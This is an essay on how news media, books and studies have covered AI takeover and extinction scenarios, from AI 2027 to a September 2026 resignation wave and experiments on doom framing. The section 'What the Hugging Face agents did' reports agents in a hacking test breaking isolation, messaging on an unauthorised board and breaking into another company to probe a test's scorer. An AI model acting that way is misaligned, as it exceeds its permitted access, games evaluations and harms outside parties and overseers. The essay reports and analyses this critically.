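Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is mainly about the long record of failed predictions. After the First World War, many thinkers and politicians expected the next war to destroy civilisation. In a 1930s debate about disarmament, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation. Later generations feared that nuclear fallout would make the planet uninhabitable, that overpopulation would bring worldwide famine in the 1970s, or that industry would run out of metals and poison the Earth. In each case, Landau-Taylor argues, serious thinkers first described something that would be fatal if it went far enough. Some of them then used looser arguments to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Journalists and activists spread these scenarios without the caveats, and after twenty or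 thirty years most people lost interest.

His description closely fits the retellings of *AI 2027*. It also identifies the weak step, which is going from the claim that a catastrophe is possible to the claim that it will come soon. In *AI 2027*, that step relies on the timelines model, which the team has had to correct more than once.

However, the record of failed predictions of catastrophe is less reassuring than it looks. If five technologies each had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so survival would be more likely than not even though each danger was alarmingly large. The record also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it.

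Warnings may have helped prevent some of the predicted disasters. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries required industry to control its pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. He takes this as evidence that industrial society can solve its problems. It can equally be evidence that alarming predictions sometimes persuade governments to solve them, in which case the predictions will look wrong afterwards.

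Landau-Taylor writes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he doesn't claim that history settles the matter. He accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time, but he wants a complete argument with no critical step left out. The magazine has also published the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) wrote that AGI would "probably kill us all". Kirsch (2025), in *Apocalypse, Constantly*, an essay for *The Atlantic* on the same history of fear, warned readers against fatalism in the face of catastrophe, which is sensible advice whether or not the danger is real.

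### Reviews of the Yudkowsky and Soares book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also differed in how far they engaged with its claim. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche likened the book to a Scientology manual, a judgement on its manner that would be just as apt if Yudkowsky and Soares turned out to be right. David Shariatmadari was more favourable in the *Guardian*, finding the book clear and its conclusions hard to accept. Neither mockery nor praise of the writing shows whether the book's claim is true.

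Adam Becker's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Atlantic* did address the reasoning. He objected that the book relies on assertion and analogy, and thought its biggest weakness was the idea of superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares could respond by defining the term more carefully or by showing that their argument requires only a machine that is better than people at planning and persuasion. Becker's headline also included the charge that such authors are useful idiots who serve the industry.

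In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that humanity will get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that this claim depends on AI improving very suddenly, and that the book does little to defend that assumption. If progress is gradual, developers might learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build a dangerous one. A reader can therefore accept everything else in the book and still reject the certainty in its title.

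## How news events bring takeover scenarios to a mass audience

The arguments over takeover scenarios had been public for years, but they suddenly filled the news in September 2026 because a 27-year-old researcher had resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X.

Journalists use the term "news peg" for an event that gives an editor a reason to run a story on a given day. A scenario's publication serves as a peg for only a week or so. The *New York Times* ran its column on *AI 2027* in the week of publication, and a month later the scenario was no longer news, though it was no less plausible. A YouTube video doesn't need a peg, because YouTube keeps recommending it for as long as people click on it. That helps explain how the 80,000 Hours video reached millions of viewers three months after other outlets had covered the story.

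Journalists can also report a signature, a resignation or an incident without judging the underlying claim. A reporter with a deadline can't establish whether AI will kill everyone, but can quickly confirm that a named person has left a company and issued a warning. A resignation adds a quarrel with an employer and a personal sacrifice to the story, and an incident adds damage that investigators can examine. Reporters can't confirm the events in a scenario because they haven't happened yet, and the company in *AI 2027* is fictional.

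### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 had come out eight days earlier. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the first of almost 34,000 people to sign, but the laboratories did not pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

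The statement did not explain how AI might cause human extinction. This probably helped it get coverage, because people who disagreed about how it might happen could still sign, and the signatories' names made it news. But readers who wanted an explanation had to look elsewhere.

How much coverage the letter and the statement got is hard to tell, because news about AI was growing quickly that spring anyway. Ryazanov's team and Roe and Perkins both stopped collecting articles at about the end of May 2023, so their figures cover the letter but hardly any of the response to the statement. Judging by Google searches for "AI extinction", attention to extinction fell quickly afterwards. Searches had not returned to that May's peak by September 2025.

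Writers kept citing the statement after it was no longer news. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, an essay on the political dangers of fear, gives it one sentence before listing p(doom) figures. Åbo Underrättelser's *Kommer AI att döda oss alla?* ("Will AI kill us all?"), a column by Linda Mannila in a Swedish-language newspaper in Finland, recalls a 2023 claim that half of all AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Mannila writes that the claim rested on the answers of 81 people. Three years later, readers were asking her about doom percentages again.

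### September 2026, day by day

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI did. These announcements "caused a stir", according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, and both companies paused some of their evaluations. By September, news stories on other subjects were mentioning the incidents as background.

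On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that current models were not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

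Hubinger's reply changed the story because companies can portray a former employee as disgruntled or badly informed, but Hubinger was a senior researcher still working at Anthropic, and he agreed with the man who had quit and gave a number. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), a story on the technology site The Next Web, covered both men by 7:33 GMT on Wednesday.

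Later on Wednesday, Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* the same day, an explainer for readers who had seen the warning and wondered what it meant. On Friday the *Los Angeles Times* published a column on whether "Coxon Day" would save humanity, an article on whether there was really a 10% chance of everyone dying, and another in which President Trump said "it's going to be fine". Four days later, readers named all three pieces in the newspaper's *Letters to the Editor* (2026).

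By the weekend the story had grown beyond Coxon. On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. EuroZprávy.cz's *Jestli nezpomalíme, AI nás všechny zabije, varují pracovníci Anthropicu* ("If we don't slow down, AI will kill us all, Anthropic staff warn") told Czech readers about the resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the essay. Another departure made the news the following Wednesday, 16 September. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) covered the resignation of Bilal Chughtai, who warned that AI "has the potential to kill us all". The piece ran on BroBible alongside stories about American football and mixed martial arts, where few readers would have gone looking for a 71-page scenario.

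The resignation contained little new evidence. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* recounts that Coxon told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would lead to later. He mainly reported what his colleagues believed, and told *WIRED* that he had heard the phrase "crunch time" from them. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it has no bearing on whether he was right. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking an ordinary researcher about the end of the world to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. That was a fair point about Coxon's job, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, whose field is AI alignment.

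Small errors made Coxon sound like more of an insider. Fortune's headline referred to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI. A Hungarian article called him an AI safety expert, though his job had been to make models more capable.

Coverage also blurred the two deadlines. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The summary of the Scripps News article on 17 September has AI exterminating humanity "within the decade", which could mean either. One correspondent of the Los Angeles Times wrote that leading researchers "tell us that there is a 10% chance", presenting one man's estimate of more than 10% as a finding of the field.

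### A hundred million views

Fortune reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Mint later reported more than 125 million views. The figures aren't directly comparable, because X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it, and one person can account for several views.

Even so, the posts probably reached more people in one night than any retelling of *AI 2027* had in a year and a half, though they held people's attention for much less time. Their 125 million views would have had to average 40 seconds each to match the 84 million viewer-minutes of the 80,000 Hours video, and most people scroll past a post in a fraction of that. The posts showed a huge audience that some researchers expect a catastrophe, but the video's smaller audience had time to follow an account of how it might happen.

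The posts led people to look for more. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* ("How do you survive an AI apocalypse?"). A rise of 5,000% means about 51 times as many searches, but Google Trends shows only relative popularity, and searches for a rare phrase can multiply easily. The timing is more informative than the size of the rise. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack and METR published an independent one. If the attack and the reports had been enough to prompt this question, searches would already have been high in August.

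The same article treats searches for survival skills as part of the trend. Searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026%, and those for water purification tablets, foraging guides and how to make stone tools rose by more than 500%. These searches are weaker evidence because people had other reasons to stock up that month, including a war in Iran that had lasted nearly half a year. The analysis also came from Nibble, an app that sells short lessons and would benefit if people felt they lacked practical knowledge. Nibble's historian, Hannah Platts, thought the interest might have less to do with runaway AI than with a wish for simpler ways of living.

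### From a story to a list of causes

People who had just heard that AI could kill them wanted to know how. A reader calling himself Pottys99 asked a panel of reporters what the main threat was ("Nuclear war, death due to breakdown of society, a virus?") and complained that it all sounded too vague to take seriously. Coxon acknowledged this weakness on X, writing that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he added. The remark appears in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, a wire story from later in the month that also ran, with the same quotations, in the *Los Angeles Times*.

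Most explainers gave readers a list rather than a story, although *AI 2027* had offered a specific scenario since April 2025, with dates, a plot and an account of how people die. The explainers by Axios and Gulf News don't mention it, and neither does Origo's *Így pusztíthatná el az emberiséget a mesterséges intelligencia* ("This is how AI could destroy humanity"), a Hungarian article that promises six terrifying scenarios from experts. CNN interviewed Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for a report that Scripps carried, but mainly about whether an AI could get hold of a virus.

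| Cause of catastrophe | Axios | Gulf News | Origo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failing infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of food and water | No | Water only, under infrastructure | Yes |
| Deepfakes and manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Misaligned or mistaken goals | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an accident |
| Concentration of power | Yes | No | No |

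The lists mix motives, opportunities and methods. In *AI 2027*, misalignment is the reason Consensus-1 wants people out of the way, its control of factories and armies gives it the opportunity, and the engineered disease is the method. Gulf News presents disease and misalignment as separate scenarios, so it offers only a human motive for the disease and only Bostrom's paper clip factories as the misaligned AI's method. The infrastructure entry isn't really a doomsday scenario. It relies on Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could soon take over much of the internet and do billions of dollars of damage, and includes the concession that such attacks might not end humanity.

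Separate entries in a list are also easier to dismiss. A reader can dismiss nuclear weapons because strict safeguards protect them. Another reporter on the panel dismissed bioweapons because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had sprayed botulism and anthrax around Tokyo and failed to kill large numbers of people, since spreading a germ is harder than choosing one. The plot of *AI 2027* avoids both objections because governments hand over control first, but a list leaves out the order of events on which that answer depends.

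The *New York Times* kept more of that link when it answered questions from nearly 1,000 readers. Enikos.gr's *Θα μας «σκοτώσει» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη;* ("Will AI 'kill' us?"), a Greek summary of the answers, includes a scenario in which companies and governments have built AI so deeply into critical infrastructure that a system could cut people off from basic goods or start a war. The reporters called this extremely hypothetical. They also said that people who warn of extinction often give few specifics, much as Coxon had admitted.

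One advantage of a list over a story is that readers learn a catastrophe could happen in several ways, so they are less likely to dismiss the whole danger if one plot turns out to be wrong. Axios used the format with some care. It separated people who use AI as a weapon from people who lose control of it, reported that today's systems can't cause such a loss of control, and warned that people mean different things by p(doom). It still listed the estimates side by side, from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to about 20% for Musk, along with Geoffrey Hinton's comment that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

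Origo was less careful. It describes a "Skynet-like" AI taking over automated laboratories, and people unknowingly working for HAL, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its nuclear section cites war games at King's College London in which AI systems used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of simulations. The result is striking, but it shows what models do in a game when someone has put them in charge of a country. The headline refers to "experts", but the article quotes only one person on any of the six scenarios. He is Gary Rivlin, who wrote the book *AI Valley*, and he worries that an AI without common sense might use up all the water. Rivlin said this to the *New York Post*, and Origo credits the *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, so the remark reached Hungarian readers at third hand.

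### What the Hugging Face agents did

The panel that answered Pottys99 also discussed the July attack. Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine sports site, reposted the exchange in English with only the reporters' first names, Aisha, Blake and Dan. The exchange probably comes from the *Guardian*, whose technology reporters include an Aisha, a Blake and a Dan. Aisha wrote that the so-called agent swarm "was doing what it was being told to do – pass a test". She thought that attributing intention to AI helped companies seeking favourable regulation, and her sources cautioned against it.

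METR's investigation supports only part of this. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. So the aim came from the test, as Aisha said, and there was no sign of a plan to harm humanity. But OpenAI had not told the agents to talk to one another or to break into another company. "Doing what it was being told to do" describes the goal but not the methods, which caused the alarm.

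Coxon erred in the other direction when he said the agents had hacked into outside systems "entirely of their own accord". The agents were in a hacking test, working towards a score that people had set. Mannila is more accurate in her column for Åbo Underrättelser, where she writes that a capable system may find unexpected ways to carry out its task, but that this isn't the same as a machine developing a will of its own and deciding to escape.

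Whether the agents "intended" anything matters less than the dispute suggests. METR uses the word "motivated", which can mean that the agents' messages and actions fit one aim better than another. An agent that pursues its assigned goal through steps its developers forbade is dangerous whether or not it has anything like a human intention. Journalists can report those steps without calling the agents rebels or implying that they followed all their instructions.

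### The coverage becomes the story

By the second half of September, journalists were writing about the coverage itself. The American public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to the dispute. In the *Irish Times*, Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) complained that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Oliver, who once ran communications at Downing Street, wrote in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?* (2026) that journalists kept repeating the same information about swarms of agents. Oliver found another terrifying claim on every visit to a news site, yet saw people in London quietly reading books. An Indian Express editorial, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, suggested a reason for such calm. People already lived with nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves, so "doomsday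 is passé" and AI was joining a list of existing threats.

The harshest criticism came from the technology writer Karl Bode, whose *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accused the press of spending weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody on the planet. Some outlets may have done so, but the more prominent pieces didn't. Axios said experts generally agree that today's chatbots "aren't plotting to end the world", and the first person Gulf News quoted was a sceptic who called the arguments sci-fi. Coxon himself said on CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. Bode's complaint that people from the AI industry supplied most of the story is better supported, since Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Chughtai had all worked for AI companies or were running them.

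### October to December

Opinion pieces followed the September wave. In mid-October, Mint's *Does AI think it is a danger to humans?* still described "daily headlines" about the end of humankind, and asked six chatbots whether AI was a threat. They all said yes, which mainly shows that their training data included similar headlines. Ball attacked the story of doom in *Prospect*'s November issue, and readers were still arguing about it in Prospect's *Letters* (2026) in December. One, from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, thought that talk of the apocalypse drew attention away from people wrongly accused of shoplifting because of facial recognition. Another, a doctoral student, thought Ball had underestimated the latest models.

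Meanwhile, the people who study the risk became more frightened. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected statements from the weeks around the start of November. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI in January had been the end of 2030, now thought the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". The magazine adds that even most people who worry about AI takeover expected such extreme risks to be a few years away.

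Much of this alarm rested on a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This finding bears directly on the central mechanism of *AI 2027*, in which each model speeds up work on the next. It was also much more substantial evidence than a resignation, although Anthropic had redacted the most important data. But the report came out two days after the American midterm elections, during what Mother Jones calls a "midterms-dominated news cycle". It also lacked a central figure and a sentence as simple as "it could kill us all". General readers would have had to know why research speed matters to find the report frightening.

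In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities were on course to outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham replied with a TikTok video about a "tipping point". The Irish news site The Journal used the exchange in *Are you worried about AI?* (2026) to invite readers to send in their worries, on everything from exams to the future of humanity.

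New events kept bringing the subject back, so in that sense attention lasted longer than in 2023. These pieces don't show whether December's coverage came close to September's, because a columnist's impression of daily headlines is not a count of articles and the search figures stop in September. An editor's request for readers' worries does suggest that the site expected to receive some. The later news events also had less and less to do with any takeover scenario. Someone who followed the news from Coxon's posts to Burnham's video would have heard many times that AI might escape human control, but could easily have reached Christmas without seeing a full account of how that would happen.

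## What the framing does to public beliefs

A takeover story can affect its audience in four ways that pollsters and commentators often conflate. People may come to think a catastrophe is possible, worry about it, rank it above other problems, or do something about it. One doesn't guarantee the next. Most people accept that an asteroid could hit the Earth without worrying about it, while nervous fliers fear a crash they know is unlikely. In The Argument's poll, most voters who expected AI to cause human extinction still left it out of their top two issues. When a study reports that a message "raised concern", the wording of its questions shows which of the four effects it measured.

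### The claim that doom talk distracts

Critics have long argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Lennard (2026) made this case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, which The Intercept published six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. She called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Her argument did not depend on whether Altman, Amodei and Musk believed their own warnings.

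The argument was already common in 2023. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made it in *Scientific American*, and the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply to them. Some experts had a milder version. One interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

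These critics could be claiming that individuals may worry less about biased algorithms after reading about extinction, or that newspapers and legislatures may give biased algorithms less attention because their space and time are limited. An experiment can test the claim about individuals fairly easily.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that test, run on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, either all about catastrophe, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real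 articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how ratings differed between people who read the catastrophe headlines and people who read nothing.

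| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
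| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all 69 were false, about three or four would come out significant by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted P-values correct for this.

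The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their belief rose by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. This is a modest effect, though the participants had read only a few lines of text. The result was repeated in Study 3 on the same scale, but not clearly on the longer scale.

The only row that suggests distraction is from Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after the adjustment. In Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one from each category, the rating rose slightly. Calculated from the unadjusted P-value of 0.45, the range compatible with the Study 3 result runs from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as the one in Study 2 is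 therefore unlikely, though a very small one is still possible. The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but its results section makes the weaker claim that there is no consistent evidence that they do.

People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is odd if they took the catastrophes literally.

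The ratings in the table measured beliefs about what AI can do, what is likely and how much it would matter, so "concern" describes them only loosely. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but people can think an outcome likely without worrying about it. The experiments are therefore good evidence about belief and weaker evidence about worry. The clearest effect was on the capability question, which was also the vaguest. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that it mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions. The team also measured support for a petition and whether people signed it, but the published article concentrates on the three ratings.

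### What the headlines could not test

The participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately. People who followed the news in September 2026 saw such headlines for weeks, and repetition could tire them or persuade them further. The participants also didn't read a story. *AI 2027* narrates the theft, the vote and the deaths in order, so its effect could be larger than that of a headline about experts who fear extinction, or of a different kind.

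The experiments also can't show how editors and legislators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, treats their results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. Lennard's complaint is mostly about what powerful people would rather discuss, so an experiment on the public's opinions doesn't refute it.

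Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists behind "AI as Normal Technology", thinks both versions of the claim have failed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because he is a prominent critic of takeover forecasts.

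The LessWrong post overstates the data when it says that catastrophe headlines "clearly" raised concern about present harms. After the adjustment, only Study 1 supports that claim, and because the control group read nothing, part of the rise may come from reading anything bad about AI. A commenter on the post asked whether talk of present harms makes people take extinction less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could help answer this, because one of their groups read only about present harms.

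### Articles, videos and a public talk

Longer pieces also seem to change people's beliefs, though the studies are weaker. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them one article or video, and asked again. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes its first study, by Alexia Georgiadis, which tested ten items on 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

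In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after a piece in the *Economist* and a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, and by 0.7 after a Fox News video about the White House's response to worries about AI. The largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction, 11 percentage points, followed Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, in which he demanded that developers shut everything down. But an interview about a six-month pause with Gary Marcus, who considers *AI 2027* a work of fiction, raised the estimate by 9 points, and the Fox News video raised it by about 8.

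The similar effects of such different items suggest a problem with the method. The Observatory had no control group, and its participants could easily guess why they were answering the same question again after a piece about AI. Some may have raised their estimates because they thought they were expected to. The Observatory's other measure, which asked people to list three possible causes of human extinction before and after, has the same weakness. Someone who adds AI to the list two minutes after watching a video about AI may just be remembering the video. The Observatory found that more trusted outlets were more persuasive, but the outlets also differed in their speakers and arguments, so trust may not be the reason.

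Nate Soares's own audience gave a similar result. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies faced little interference. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this was a move of one answer box, because the boxes in that range were 20 points wide.

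Most of the change came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The study can't show how a typical audience would react, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, about half of them didn't complete both surveys, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, since newcomers are hearing the arguments for the first time.

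The survey also shows how easily a poll can make an issue look urgent. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it. The question, like those in most polls about worry, didn't require people to choose between problems.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to testing a takeover-style scenario against other kinds of writing. He surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and randomly assigned each person one of four readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional account of the near future. The others were a sober summary of the danger by Russell, an older warning about technology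 in general, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Opinions barely moved, and Field couldn't show that any of the readings had a significant effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could only have detected a large difference. It still suggests that a few pages of vivid narrative won't overturn an expert's view. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one participant said it contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

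Field found that his participants' opinions clustered around two views, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they can't. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found a similar division in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and 27 in 2023, after it. They describe three debates through which people make sense of AI: whether developers design its abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether it is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

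A takeover scenario takes a side in all three debates. Its AI acquires goals that nobody designed, acts on them like a mind, and gives the reader a reason to want a slowdown. Someone who already thinks of AI as software may therefore reject the story at the first scene in which a model wants something, long before dates come up. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on the frames they already have. Their study was designed to develop a theory, not test one, so it can't show how often this happens or whether a particular story changes anyone's frame.

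### The "killer robots" label

The experiments closest to the question of fiction and forecast are about autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse them of using films to frighten the public. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether this works and described the result in Good Authority, a political science research site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on the weapons, and varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots". They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views, so that they had the films in mind, and half answered them afterwards.

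Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter concluded that most of the public's hostility comes from the weapons themselves. Carpenter reports that in an earlier survey, the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" neither raised nor lowered support for the campaign. She adds that the term does seem to affect how the media cover it. A science-fiction label may therefore affect whether editors run a story more than what readers conclude from it.

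Framing could still matter more for takeover scenarios. Most people can picture an armed drone and already have opinions about war, so a nickname for one adds little. They know much less about misaligned superintelligence, and people without settled opinions may rely more on whether a text is labeled a story or a forecast.

None of the studies described here gave two groups the same takeover scenario and told one that it was a short story and the other that it was a forecast, so confident claims about how the label affects readers are guesses. Researchers could test the effect cheaply by giving both groups the same ten pages of *AI 2027* with different introductions, asking about belief, worry, priority and willingness to sign a petition, and surveying them again a month later.

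### Making a danger imaginable, or easy to wave away

Some people hope fiction will help, arguing that nobody prepares for a danger they can't picture. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After* with changing public opinion and cite evidence that the television series *Black Mirror* influences how people discuss technology. Both works seem to have had an effect even though they were openly fictional.

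The opposing fear is that fiction gives people a reason to dismiss warnings about AI. Field suggests that public debate often presents cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator, and that few people encounter the technical arguments. One of his respondents thought the biggest misconception about AI risk was that machines would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". People who think this is the argument for AI risk have good reason to reject it.

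The Observatory's list question provides some evidence on both sides. In its first study, more than 90% of participants left AI, robots and anything similar off their lists of three likely causes of human extinction, and wrote down causes such as pandemics, asteroids and climate change. This surprised a commenter who had assumed, probably correctly, that nearly everyone knew *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Decades of popular films had given people a clear picture of machines killing humans, but that was evidently not enough to make most of them think of it when asked what might really happen. The share naming AI has risen about fivefold since then, while the films are the same, so the change must come from something else, such as the news or people's own use of AI.

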